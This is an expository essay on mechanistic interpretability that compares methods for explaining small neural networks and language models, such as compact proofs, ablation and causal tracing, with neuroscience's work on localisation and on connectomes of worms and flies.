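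The first proof gives the best guarantee but requires no understanding of the model, so we have to judge the guarantee together with the length of the proof. The second proof is about four million times shorter, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation, and the gap between 61% and 99.9% measures how much that explanation leaves out.

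Much of the gap comes from small remainders that the researchers couldn't explain. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is a simple pattern plus a small remainder. A proof that doesn't multiply the matrices in full has to assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way. This assumption made the possible error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was useless. Suppose 100 remainders each add either 0.1 or −0.1 to a score. If their signs are random, the total will usually be between about −1 and 1, but in the worst case it is 10 in either direction. If the right answer leads by 5, the model will almost always be right, but this kind of proof can't show it.

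Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. That would be a serious problem for guarantees about large models, because these results come from one-layer networks and errors can grow with each additional layer.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) has since recommended compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing the worst case with the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that funded their work, now looks for estimates of the typical case instead of proofs.

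### Tiny networks that nobody has fully explained

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of small networks as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large ones completely. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 weights and do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC had studied three of the networks for this task closely:

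| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 lists | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 5 of 16 neurons described |

Under ARC's strict standard, a complete explanation must produce an estimate of the model's accuracy from its weights instead of from test results. ARC then counts the surprising facts the estimate relies on, with one bit for each yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to be true or false. The explanation of the smallest network uses about 40 bits, which is plausibly as many as training needed to find the network. Checking a deep network case by case would use far more bits than its weights contain, so listing the cases doesn't count as an explanation.

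ARC also uses an easier test, which the estimate passes if it is as accurate as one from random trials that use the same amount of computing. For the 432-weight network, a computer can run about 1,800 random lists almost instantly and estimate the accuracy to within roughly half a percentage point. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match this by reasoning from the weights.

ARC has described five neurons in the 432-weight network, and each has a clear function. The network reads the list one number at a time. Suppose it has read 4, 9 and 6. One neuron holds the largest number before the latest, which is 9. A second holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that record, which is 0. A third holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest, which is 3. A fourth holds the same gap calculated without the second-latest number, which is 0. Comparing the third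 and fourth values shows that the largest number was the second-latest. The fifth neuron holds the gap calculated without the third-latest number.

Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not separate them into parts like these. Its approximations also became less accurate for the more complex neurons. Readers who took up the challenge got further. One found a formula that closely fits several neurons' activations, and another found that removing almost any neuron badly damages the network. But these findings mostly describe what the neurons did in tests, and ARC wanted an account derived from the weights.

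The result doesn't show that large models are even harder to explain, because in a network with 16 neurons, each one may have to do several jobs. ARC built a network by hand that does the same task with 22 neurons, and it is both easier to understand and more accurate, at 99%. Large models have spare neurons, so they could be cleaner, as Cammarata expects. ARC argues that understanding a language model completely requires first being able to understand networks like these, since language models can easily do the same tasks. That doesn't quite follow, because a language model might use a simpler method. Still, it is a bad sign for complete explanations that one of the most careful attempts got stuck on a network with 432 weights. Similarly, a map of the roundworm's 302 nerve cells hasn't by itself explained how the worm behaves.

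### Why labels don't compose by themselves

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process invoices. For each one, the agent either pays or asks a person. Three of its neurons each have an accurate label:

- neuron A fires when an invoice is urgent
- neuron B fires when the manager is away
- neuron C fires when the supplier has a new bank account

Each of the three neurons adds 1 to the score for paying when it is on, and the agent pays if the total is above 2.5. If one or two are on, the total is at most 2 and the agent asks a person. If all three are on, the total is 3 and the agent pays. This leaves it open to fraud, because it pays an urgent invoice to an unfamiliar account when nobody is there to check.

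Each label is accurate, and would still be if it mentioned that the neuron slightly favours paying. But the danger comes from the threshold and the sizes of the three contributions, which a short label leaves out. Ablating one neuron at a time on invoices that activate only one or two wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the agent asks a person whether or not that neuron is ablated.

The number of combinations to check grows from eight for three neurons to more than a billion for thirty. A short formula covers all 12,769 pairs of inputs to the network that adds, but there may be no such formula for how a model treats invoices.

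### Inputs that nobody tested

An explanation can also fail because researchers developed it on the wrong inputs. A natural label for one of ARC's five neurons is "the largest number before the latest", but ReLU can't output a negative number, so the neuron outputs 0 when all the earlier numbers are negative. ARC draws its numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, so the nine earlier numbers are all negative in only about one list in 512. Someone who looked at a hundred lists would probably not notice the problem, but the label would be wrong for every list of negative numbers, such as winter temperatures in Siberia.

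Language models have many more unusual inputs. testingthewaters suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts designed to make it break its rules. The tests could also use strange tokens known to trigger odd behaviour, and documents that developers emphasised in training, such as a statement of the values a model should have. These are proposed experiments, not evidence that the descriptions fail. The post also proposes that an explanation should help someone predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. A description that works only on ordinary text could easily fail this test, since people can often guess what a model will do with such text from the prompt alone.

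### Showing that a behaviour is absent

Testing can't rule out a behaviour unless it covers every input, and a proof that a model is right on most inputs can't rule it out either. Gross and colleagues prove an accuracy of at least 95.3%, which still allows mistakes on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the behaviour could occur on any of these.

To guarantee that a behavior is absent, we need a limit that holds for every input. Suppose the company changes its agent so that neurons A, B and C can each add at most 0.8 to the score for paying. Together they can add at most 2.4, which is below the threshold of 2.5, so they can never trigger a payment by themselves. But if 1,000 other neurons can each add up to 0.01, the worst case rises to 12.4 and the guarantee is lost, even if those small contributions nearly always cancel out. The same problem ruined the shorter proofs about finding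 the largest number.

A proof also requires an exact definition of the behaviour. A formula can easily define "gives the largest of four numbers", but nobody has a formula that separates fraudulent invoices from honest ones. A company could instead prove that its agent never pays a new account without asking. That rule is exact, but it would also delay many honest payments.

An estimate is easier to get than a guarantee and can still be useful. For its 10-weight network, ARC worked out the error rate of about one in 13,000 from a few calculations, whereas random testing would have taken tens of thousands of trials. If researchers could do this for a language model, they could estimate how often it would do something too rare to show up in tests. ARC considers this one of the main uses of its research.

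However, an estimate can be badly wrong if it treats related events as independent. If 1% of invoices are urgent, 1% arrive while the manager is away and 1% name a new account, and these events are independent, then all three should occur together in about one invoice in a million. But a fraudster who knows when the manager is on holiday can combine all three in the first invoice they send.

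## Localising functions in brains and in language models

Localisation of function means assigning a mental or computational function to a particular place in a brain or a model. Neuroscientists have argued about it for more than 160 years, mainly using evidence from damaging parts of the brain, stimulating them and measuring their activity. Interpretability researchers now do all three to language models, and have run into many of the same problems.

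### From Broca's patient to the face area

In April 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined a dying man called Louis Victor Leborgne, who for about 21 years had been able to say little except "tan". Leborgne still seemed to understand much of what people said. He died within days, and Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. Later that year he found damage in nearly the same place in a second patient, who could say only five words. These cases persuaded many doctors that a specific mental ability could depend on a specific part of the brain.

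But Leborgne's damage was extensive and had probably spread over many years, so it was hard to tell which part of it had caused his loss of speech. Broca kept both brains whole, and in 2007 Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned them. The damage went much deeper than Broca could see from the surface, and included fibres that connect the front of the brain to the back. Patients whose damage is confined to Broca's area often recover much of their speech. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) instead describes a network of frontal and temporal areas in the left hemisphere that is selective for language and causally important for it.

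In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes and removed different amounts of cortex from different places. The more cortex a rat lost, the more errors it made, and the location of the loss mattered much less. Lashley called this mass action.

Lashley's maze result doesn't show that every part of the cortex does the same job. Suppose a rat can find its way by sight, touch or smell, each sense depends on a different area of the cortex, and losing a sense adds five errors. Removing any one area then adds five errors, and removing any two adds ten. The number of errors depends only on how much cortex the rat has lost, even though each area has its own function. A maze is a poor test of localisation because a rat can solve it in several ways. Lashley also found that rats needed their visual cortex to tell visual patterns apart.

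Functional MRI later let researchers study localisation in healthy people by measuring the changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in nerve cell activity. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun found an area on the underside of the brain that responded more strongly to faces than to common objects in 12 of the 15 people they scanned. In further tests it responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands, so it wasn't responding to just any picture or body part.

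James Haxby and colleagues challenged this view of the area in 2001. They showed six people pictures from eight categories, including faces, cats, shoes and chairs, and compared the patterns of activity across a large region that included the face area. Using only these patterns, they could tell with 96% accuracy which of two categories a person was looking at. They did almost as well after leaving out the places that responded most strongly to those two categories. Weak responses can carry information too. For example, a place that responds with a strength of 10 to faces, 4 to shoes and 2 to chairs also distinguishes shoes from chairs.

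The two findings are compatible, because Kanwisher's team had found where the response to faces was strongest, and Haxby's had found where an experimenter could get information about many categories. Neither showed which activity the brain uses. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues got better evidence about faces by passing a small current through the face area of a man who had electrodes in his brain because of his epilepsy. He said the face of the person in front of him had changed into someone else's, while other things looked much the same. The face area's activity therefore affects how people see faces, but its weak responses to shoes may not affect how they see shoes.

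### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | A function depends on the damaged tissue, or on fibres that pass through it | What the tissue computes, or what it contributes if other parts compensate |
| Stimulation | Changing the activity at a site changes what someone perceives or does | What the site normally does, or whether the effect arises there or further along its connections |
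| Functional MRI | Activity in a place rises or falls during a task | Whether the task needs that activity, or what individual cells are doing |
| Recording from single cells | What a cell's firing goes along with, to within milliseconds | Whether the firing causes the behaviour, or what unrecorded cells are doing |

Functional MRI is coarse. A cube of cortex three millimetres across contains hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, and a scan measures their combined effect on the blood over several seconds. If half the cells respond only to faces and half only to houses, the cube can look equally active for both.

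Lesions can mislead because some tasks are harder than others. If a patient can count but can't do algebra after a stroke, the stroke may have damaged something that algebra needs and counting doesn't, or it may have made all thinking harder. Researchers therefore look for double dissociations, in which two patients have each lost an ability that the other kept. Some people with severe language loss can still do arithmetic, and others speak fluently but can't calculate, so a difference in difficulty can't explain both cases.

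### A map of one decision across the brain

Until recently, most recordings from nerve cells covered only a few regions where researchers expected to find something. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between European and US laboratories, instead placed its probes in a grid across the mouse brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice and 279 brain areas. The 699 probes picked up 621,733 separate signals. Many of these combined the activity of several cells, but 75,708 clearly came from single cells. A mouse has roughly 70 million nerve cells, so 75,708 is about one in a thousand.

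The mice saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel with their front paws to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong one led to a burst of noise and a two-second wait. On some trials the patch was invisible, but the mice still got 58.7% of these right, compared with 50% for random guessing. They could beat chance because in each stretch of 20 to 100 trials the patch was on one side 80% of the time.

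The main results were:

| Signal | How widespread it was |
|---|---|
| Which side the patch was on | About 0.5% of cells, first in visual areas and later in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain |
| Which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel | About 4% of cells, in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum |
| Whether the mouse was right | Nearly every region |
| How fast the wheel was moving | 163 of the 201 regions in the main analysis |

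A region can seem to carry a signal that it doesn't. The mice chose correctly 81.4% of the time, so activity that reflected only the mouse's choice would also predict the patch's side about 81% of the time. To get the percentages of cells in the table, the researchers compared trials that differed in only one respect. This was harder for reward, because mice lick when they get water. Activity in many regions rose and fell with the licking, about ten times a second, and the researchers suspect that much of the apparent reward signal comes from movement.

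Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the results rule out a model in which only a few systems handle a decision like this. This is right about where decision-related signals appear, but the recordings don't show that all these regions help to make the decision. Some might only receive signals about its outcome, for example to prepare the body for the movement. In earlier experiments, silencing regions with strong decision signals sometimes had little effect on behaviour. Newer probes record from more places at once, and Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, decoded mice's licking movements from more than 20 regions. Researchers still need to interfere with regions to find out which ones a movement depends on.

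The task also explained only a small part of the variation in individual cells' activity. Most of the variation may have come from other movements, or from processes unrelated to the timing of the task.

### Cells that respond to combinations

Many nerve cells respond to combinations of variables, such as the colour of a light and the rule that applies to it. This property, called mixed selectivity, makes it hard to assign a cell to a single function.

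Suppose a monkey has to turn left for a red light and right for a green one, but a tone sometimes reverses the rule. Let c be 0 for red and 1 for green, and let r be 1 if there is a tone and 0 otherwise. The monkey should turn right when exactly one of these is 1. Suppose a cell further along adds up c and r, with any weights, and fires if the total passes a threshold. If this cell fires for green alone and for the tone alone, but not when neither is present, it must also fire when both are present, which is wrong. The problem disappears if another cell, m, fires only when both are present:

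$$
c + r - 2m = 0, 1, 1, 0
$$

All four results are right, for red and green without a tone and for red and green with one. Cells that respond to combinations therefore let simple cells further along follow complicated rules. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported that many cells in monkeys' prefrontal cortex respond to combinations in this way. These responses produced less varied patterns on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that responding to combinations helps the monkeys do the task.

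Mixed selectivity resembles polysemanticity, but the cell m fires when green *and* the tone are present, whereas InceptionV1's best-known neuron fires for cats *or* cars. An experimenter who varied only the colour would be confused, because m would respond to green in some sessions and not in others. The cell can still be described briefly and accurately as "green with a tone", while a description of a neuron that fires for either of two unrelated things has to list both.

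Researchers also usually explain the two differently: mixed selectivity is useful because it combines variables, while superposition saves space and creates interference as a side effect. However, neuroscientists usually vary only a few things in an experiment, while interpretability researchers can search billions of words for anything that activates an artificial neuron. A nerve cell that responds to a sensible combination of variables in one task could also respond to many unrelated things that nobody has tested.

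### The transistors for Donkey Kong

Neuroscientists seldom know how the part of the brain they study works, so they can't easily check whether their methods give the right answer. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This chip ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran an Atari games console. A simulation of the chip let the researchers read or change the state of all 3,510 transistors.

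Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether it could still start three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 were each needed for one or two of the games. By the logic of lesion studies, a transistor needed for only one game would be specialised for that game.

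The chip's transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two binary digits, and each program uses them in different combinations. None was designed for a particular game. Suppose one transistor is needed only to carry a 1 when both of the last digits are 1. If Donkey Kong adds two odd numbers while it starts up and the other two games tested don't, removing the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. The transistor would no longer seem specific to Donkey Kong if someone tested a fourth game that adds two odd numbers.

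Other methods also gave misleading results. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some nerve cells respond most to certain stimuli. Jonas and Kording showed five of these transistors, and knew that none had a direct role in setting the brightness. The average activity of whole regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like a brain's, but these were by-products of the chip's calculations.

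Lesions may work better on brains than on chips, because damage to one nerve cell rarely matters much in a large brain, and brain areas are probably more specialised than a processor's transistors. The games were also a crude test, and the researchers say that lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition. But neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because even a simple task involves attention, perception, memory and movement. The experiment is still strong evidence that a part can be necessary for one of the behaviours tested without being specialised for it.

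### Where a model stores a fact

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to find where a language model holds information about a fact. It restores one part of a damaged run instead of damaging one part of a healthy run:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
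2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace the vector at one token and layer with the vector from the healthy run, and see how much of the probability comes back.

Researchers can express the effect as a fraction:

$$
\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{healthy}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}
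$$

If restoring a vector raises the probability to 0.5, for example, the effect is 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once. Meng and colleagues found large average effects in the early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They then built ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the output matrix of one of these layers. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

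Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, and used ROME to edit each fact at different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). It was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

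ROME succeeded so often that there was little variation to explain. It scored 99% on average at layer 6, and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

The residual stream suggests why an edit can work at a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 4 to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that ends up adding 10 to the score for "Chicago" will change the answer, even though the original fact is still in place. Hase and colleagues write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

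Causal tracing can still show which vectors carry the information during a run, but a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact. The experiments used short factual prompts and models that are small by today's standards, so the exact numbers may differ for larger models or other prompts. A fact may not have a single location, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got one wrong.

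### When other parts compensate

Ablation can also understate what a part does. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When they ablated these heads, the model still did fairly well, and other heads that had been contributing little began to do the same job, an effect researchers call self-repair.

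Suppose the main heads add 3 to the score for "Mary", and the backup heads add 2, but only when the main heads are ablated. Ablating only the main heads then lowers the score by 1, a third of what they normally contribute. Ablating the backup heads alone has no effect, but ablating both groups lowers the score by 3.

Some self-repair happens because many models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before computing the output. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and its first number is the score for the right answer. Rescaling the stream to a length of 1 makes that score 0.6. If a head contributed (1, 1), ablating it leaves (2, 3), with a length of about 3.6. The rescaled score is then about 0.55, but it would have been 0.4 if the model had still divided by 5. Rescaling has undone most of the damage without any other part taking over the head's job.

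In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found self-repair between whole attention layers, in which one layer compensates for the loss of another. It occurred even in a model trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Models can therefore develop self-repair without being trained with parts missing.

Brains also compensate for damage, but much of a person's recovery from a stroke takes weeks or months and involves changes in connections between nerve cells, whereas a model compensates within a single run, without any change to its weights. Researchers can also separate an attention head's own contribution from the compensation for its loss by calculating what the head adds directly to the score before they ablate it, which they can't do for an area of someone's brain.

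### Language areas in language models

Neuroscientists find a person's language network by comparing the brain's responses to sentences with its responses to lists of made-up words. *The LLM Language Network* (2025), by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, applied the same comparison to 18 language models. Ablating the most language-selective units harmed performance on language tasks more than ablating the same number of other units.

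In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that this shows a language network. A few units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to pick these units, and setting them to zero can ruin a model's performance on any task. A unit's activation may also almost never be zero, so setting it to zero can make the model fail by giving later layers an input unlike any in training. It is safer to replace a unit's activation with its value on a similar prompt that has a different answer.

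The same concern applies to some results about grammar. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 5,228 neurons, 1.1% of a model's total, changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it only 3.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but weaker evidence that they are specialised for grammar, because many random neurons are almost inactive on any given word. A better comparison would disable neurons that are just as active but that the method didn't select.

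#### Do grammar tasks share a circuit?

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in five models with two billion to eight billion weights each. Five of their ten tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five tested its use, such as recalling a capital city. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 1,000 connections each and share 200, the overlap is 200/1,800, or 0.11.

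Circuits for tasks about the form of language had a median overlap of 0.15 with each other and 0.11 with circuits for tasks about its use, so no single circuit handled grammar. But a circuit for one form task usually performed other form tasks better than it performed tasks about use, so circuits can apparently do similar work with mostly different connections.

The small overlap between language models' circuits for different grammar tasks doesn't show that models are less unified than brains. Two grammar tasks can activate the same small cube of cortex on a brain scan while using different cells inside it. Nobody has compared people's grammar circuits connection by connection, and the overlap might be small in brains too.

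The answer also depends on which tasks researchers compare. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found shared units across a narrower group of grammar tasks, all involving agreement between words.

#### Four kinds of reasoning

The broadest study so far, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), supports a fairly clear division of labour. It tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in four domains, each corresponding to a network that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain.

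The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by how strongly the model's preference between the two answers depends on that activation. If the activation goes from 2 to 5, and each extra unit lowers the preference for the original answer by 0.4, the estimated effect is 3 × −0.4 = −1.2. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, replaced those neurons' activations with their values from the other prompt, and tested the model on different tasks:

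| Domain of the replaced neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning, such as arithmetic and code | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Reasoning about the physical world | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Reasoning about people | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The study found a double dissociation across four domains. When the researchers disabled neurons for physical reasoning, the models wrote grammatical sentences that reached wrong conclusions. When they disabled language neurons, the models mostly reasoned well but made grammatical mistakes. Their method avoids the problem with setting activations to zero, although doing so gave similar results.

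Tasks in the same domain might share neurons only because they share words. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, which represents the meanings of words but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the other domains, but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This suggests that shared words alone don't explain why tasks that need the same kind of reasoning share neurons. As a weak model, GPT-2 may also represent meanings less well, but separate checks on the prompts' similarity supported the same conclusion.

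The domains still aren't completely separate. The overlap between the neurons for two tasks was 12.9% on average within a domain and 3.0% across domains. If each task has 1,000 important neurons, two tasks in the same domain share only about 230 of them. The neurons for reasoning about people also had a fairly small effect, so models probably use many others for this, or compensate when they lose some.

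Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. One older explanation for modularity is that brains save energy by using few cells at a time. Training does not reward language models for keeping neurons inactive, so the results show that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy. They are weaker evidence that any intelligent system would divide its work in the same way as a human brain, because language models learn from text that people wrote.

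#### Different measures, different places

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The study looked for neurons specific to Chinese and to English in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating the English neurons had an effect indistinguishable from zero in 12 of them. The difference between the two languages reversed under another measure of importance, so a researcher who had used only one measure could have confidently localised functions in a way that the other contradicted. Taking both languages together, ablation harmed the targeted language more in all 17 models, so some specialisation was real, although the study used only 44 test sentences in each language.

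*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compared models with brain scans of English, Chinese and French speakers. Removing weights that mattered for all the languages disrupted the models generally and made them worse at predicting activity in people's language areas. Removing weights specific to one language had smaller and more selective effects. This suggests a large shared system with smaller parts for each language, but a model can predict a brain's activity without working the way the brain does.

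### What a location reveals about a mechanism

A function's location means something different in a brain than in a model. A nerve cell's position limits which cells it can easily connect to, so knowing where a function takes place helps researchers work out what information it receives and where its results go. In the mouse recordings, signals indicating which side the patch was on appeared in the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, in the primary visual cortex after 42, and in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120. This order fits the known visual pathway and suggests that the later regions use visual information instead of detecting the patch themselves.

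In a transformer, a neuron's layer gives similar information about order, because a neuron in layer 20 can't affect layer 10 while the model is processing the same token. But a neuron's position within its layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their input and output weights, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Locating a function within a layer therefore means finding a set of neurons that could be anywhere in that layer.

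Location isn't essential to a brain's functions either. Han and colleagues note that some people process language mainly in the right hemisphere with no apparent disadvantage, and that children who lose a whole hemisphere to epilepsy surgery can develop almost normally. The same mechanism might be working in a different place, or a different mechanism might have taken over, and we can't tell which from the location alone.

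Knowing where a function is located can be useful even without knowing how it works. Surgeons removing a brain tumour often keep the patient awake and stimulate the nearby cortex to find places where the current interrupts speech, so that they can avoid cutting there. They don't need to know how those places produce speech. Similarly, a developer could monitor neurons that reliably become active during a certain kind of reasoning, even if nobody knew how the model reasons.

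To explain how a function works, researchers also have to find out how each part's output depends on its input. Jonas and Kording regard localisation as only an early step towards this. In the network that learned modular addition, for example, ablation could have shown that the MLP neurons were necessary, but not that they were combining positions on circles. The researchers discovered that by studying the network's weights and activations. Researchers can't yet do the same for most of the human brain, because they don't know the exact connections between its cells or how each cell responds to the signals it receives.

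## What a complete wiring diagram of a brain explains

Researchers have mapped nearly all the connections between nerve cells in a few small animals. Such a map, called a connectome, is the closest thing a brain has to a neural network's published weights. One for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has been available since 1986, so researchers have had 40 years to find out how much a wiring diagram explains.

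### The worm's 302 neurons

To make the first connectome, researchers in Cambridge cut worms into thousands of thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each nerve cell by hand from one picture to the next. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that this work left a major gap in the map of the nerve cord along the worm's underside. The 302 neurons are so consistent from worm to worm that each has a name and researchers can find it in any animal.

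In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the wiring predicts where signals go. They bred worms whose neurons switch on under purple light and glow more brightly when active. They then activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. About 6% of these pairs met a strict standard for a reliable response.

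The wiring helped predict which pairs these were. A neuron was more likely to respond to another if the two were directly connected than if they were several steps apart. But many directly connected pairs showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly when the wiring predicted almost no response. The researchers also ran a simulation based on the connectome and compared the predicted size of each response with the real size. The simulation scored below 0 on R², a measure that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time.

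One reason is that a connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons, but not reliably how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. Suppose neuron C receives ten synapses from A and four from B. If every synapse excites C with a strength of 1, C's input is 14 when both A and B fire. If B's synapses instead inhibit C and are three times as strong, the input is 10 − 12 = −2, and C does not fire. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. When Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements, the predictions improved but were still poor, so something else must also have been missing.

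Some signals don't use the wiring. Neurons can release chemicals called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron it doesn't connect to directly. In mutant worms that can't release these chemicals properly, the responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way, and they think the true number is higher.

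The worm's internal state also affects how its neurons respond to each other. A neuron sometimes responded to another in one trial but not in the next, and a response sometimes changed from excitation to inhibition. The researchers attribute this variation to recent experience, to chemicals that adjust how neurons behave, and to differences between worms. A fixed wiring diagram can't explain why the same connection behaves differently at different times.

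The comparison may somewhat understate how much the wiring explains. The researchers held the worms still, and the genetic changes slowed them to an average of 0.02 millimetres per second, instead of 0.15. The simulation also assumed how quickly neurons respond, and wrong assumptions would make the connectome look less informative than it is. Drifting chemicals may matter less in large brains, where they have further to travel. But the case of RID doesn't depend on the simulation, and by itself shows that the connectome leaves out signals that affect the worm's neurons within seconds.

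A connectome describes a brain less completely than weights describe a language model. The weights give the exact strength and sign of every connection, and the model's parts influence each other only through those connections.

### From the worm to the mouse

Mapping became much faster once software could trace neurons through the images, although people still have to correct its mistakes. These are the main maps so far:

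| Tissue | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | About 10,000 |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | 3,000 | About 500,000 |
| Adult female fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| Human, about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 2024 | About 16,000 | About 150 million |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 2025 | About 60,000 excitatory neurons | About 500 million |
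| Adult female fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | About 160,000 | Roughly 100 million |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | More than 300 million, by one report |

The synapse counts depend on what researchers include. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports that software detected about 130 million synapses in the female fly's brain, but only 54.5 million of them joined two reconstructed neurons. The figure for the male fly comes from *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* in The New Indian Express, which doesn't describe how the researchers counted.

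Even a complete map leaves many connections unidentified. Bates, Phelps and colleagues mapped a female fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026). They could identify the neurons on both sides of only 18% of the synapses they detected. Even so, connection strengths between neuron types agreed well with earlier maps.

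To study how a fly controls its body, Bates and colleagues used their map to estimate how much each neuron influences every other. They found that the neurons that move a body part get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part. A leg, for instance, has its own feedback loops. Longer connections coordinate the loops, and brain regions for learning and navigation supervise them. Nobody could have worked out this overall design by studying one region at a time. But the researchers calculated the influences from the wiring by assuming that signals spread linearly, and the worm results are a reason to check those calculations by experiment.

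The same wiring diagram can lead to different conclusions under different assumptions. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* notes that analyses of the fly's network find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread easily across the whole brain. But its own analysis suggests that the brain's activity is best described in terms of small groups of neurons, with each group having little effect on the others. Researchers will have to stimulate neurons in living flies to find out which is right.

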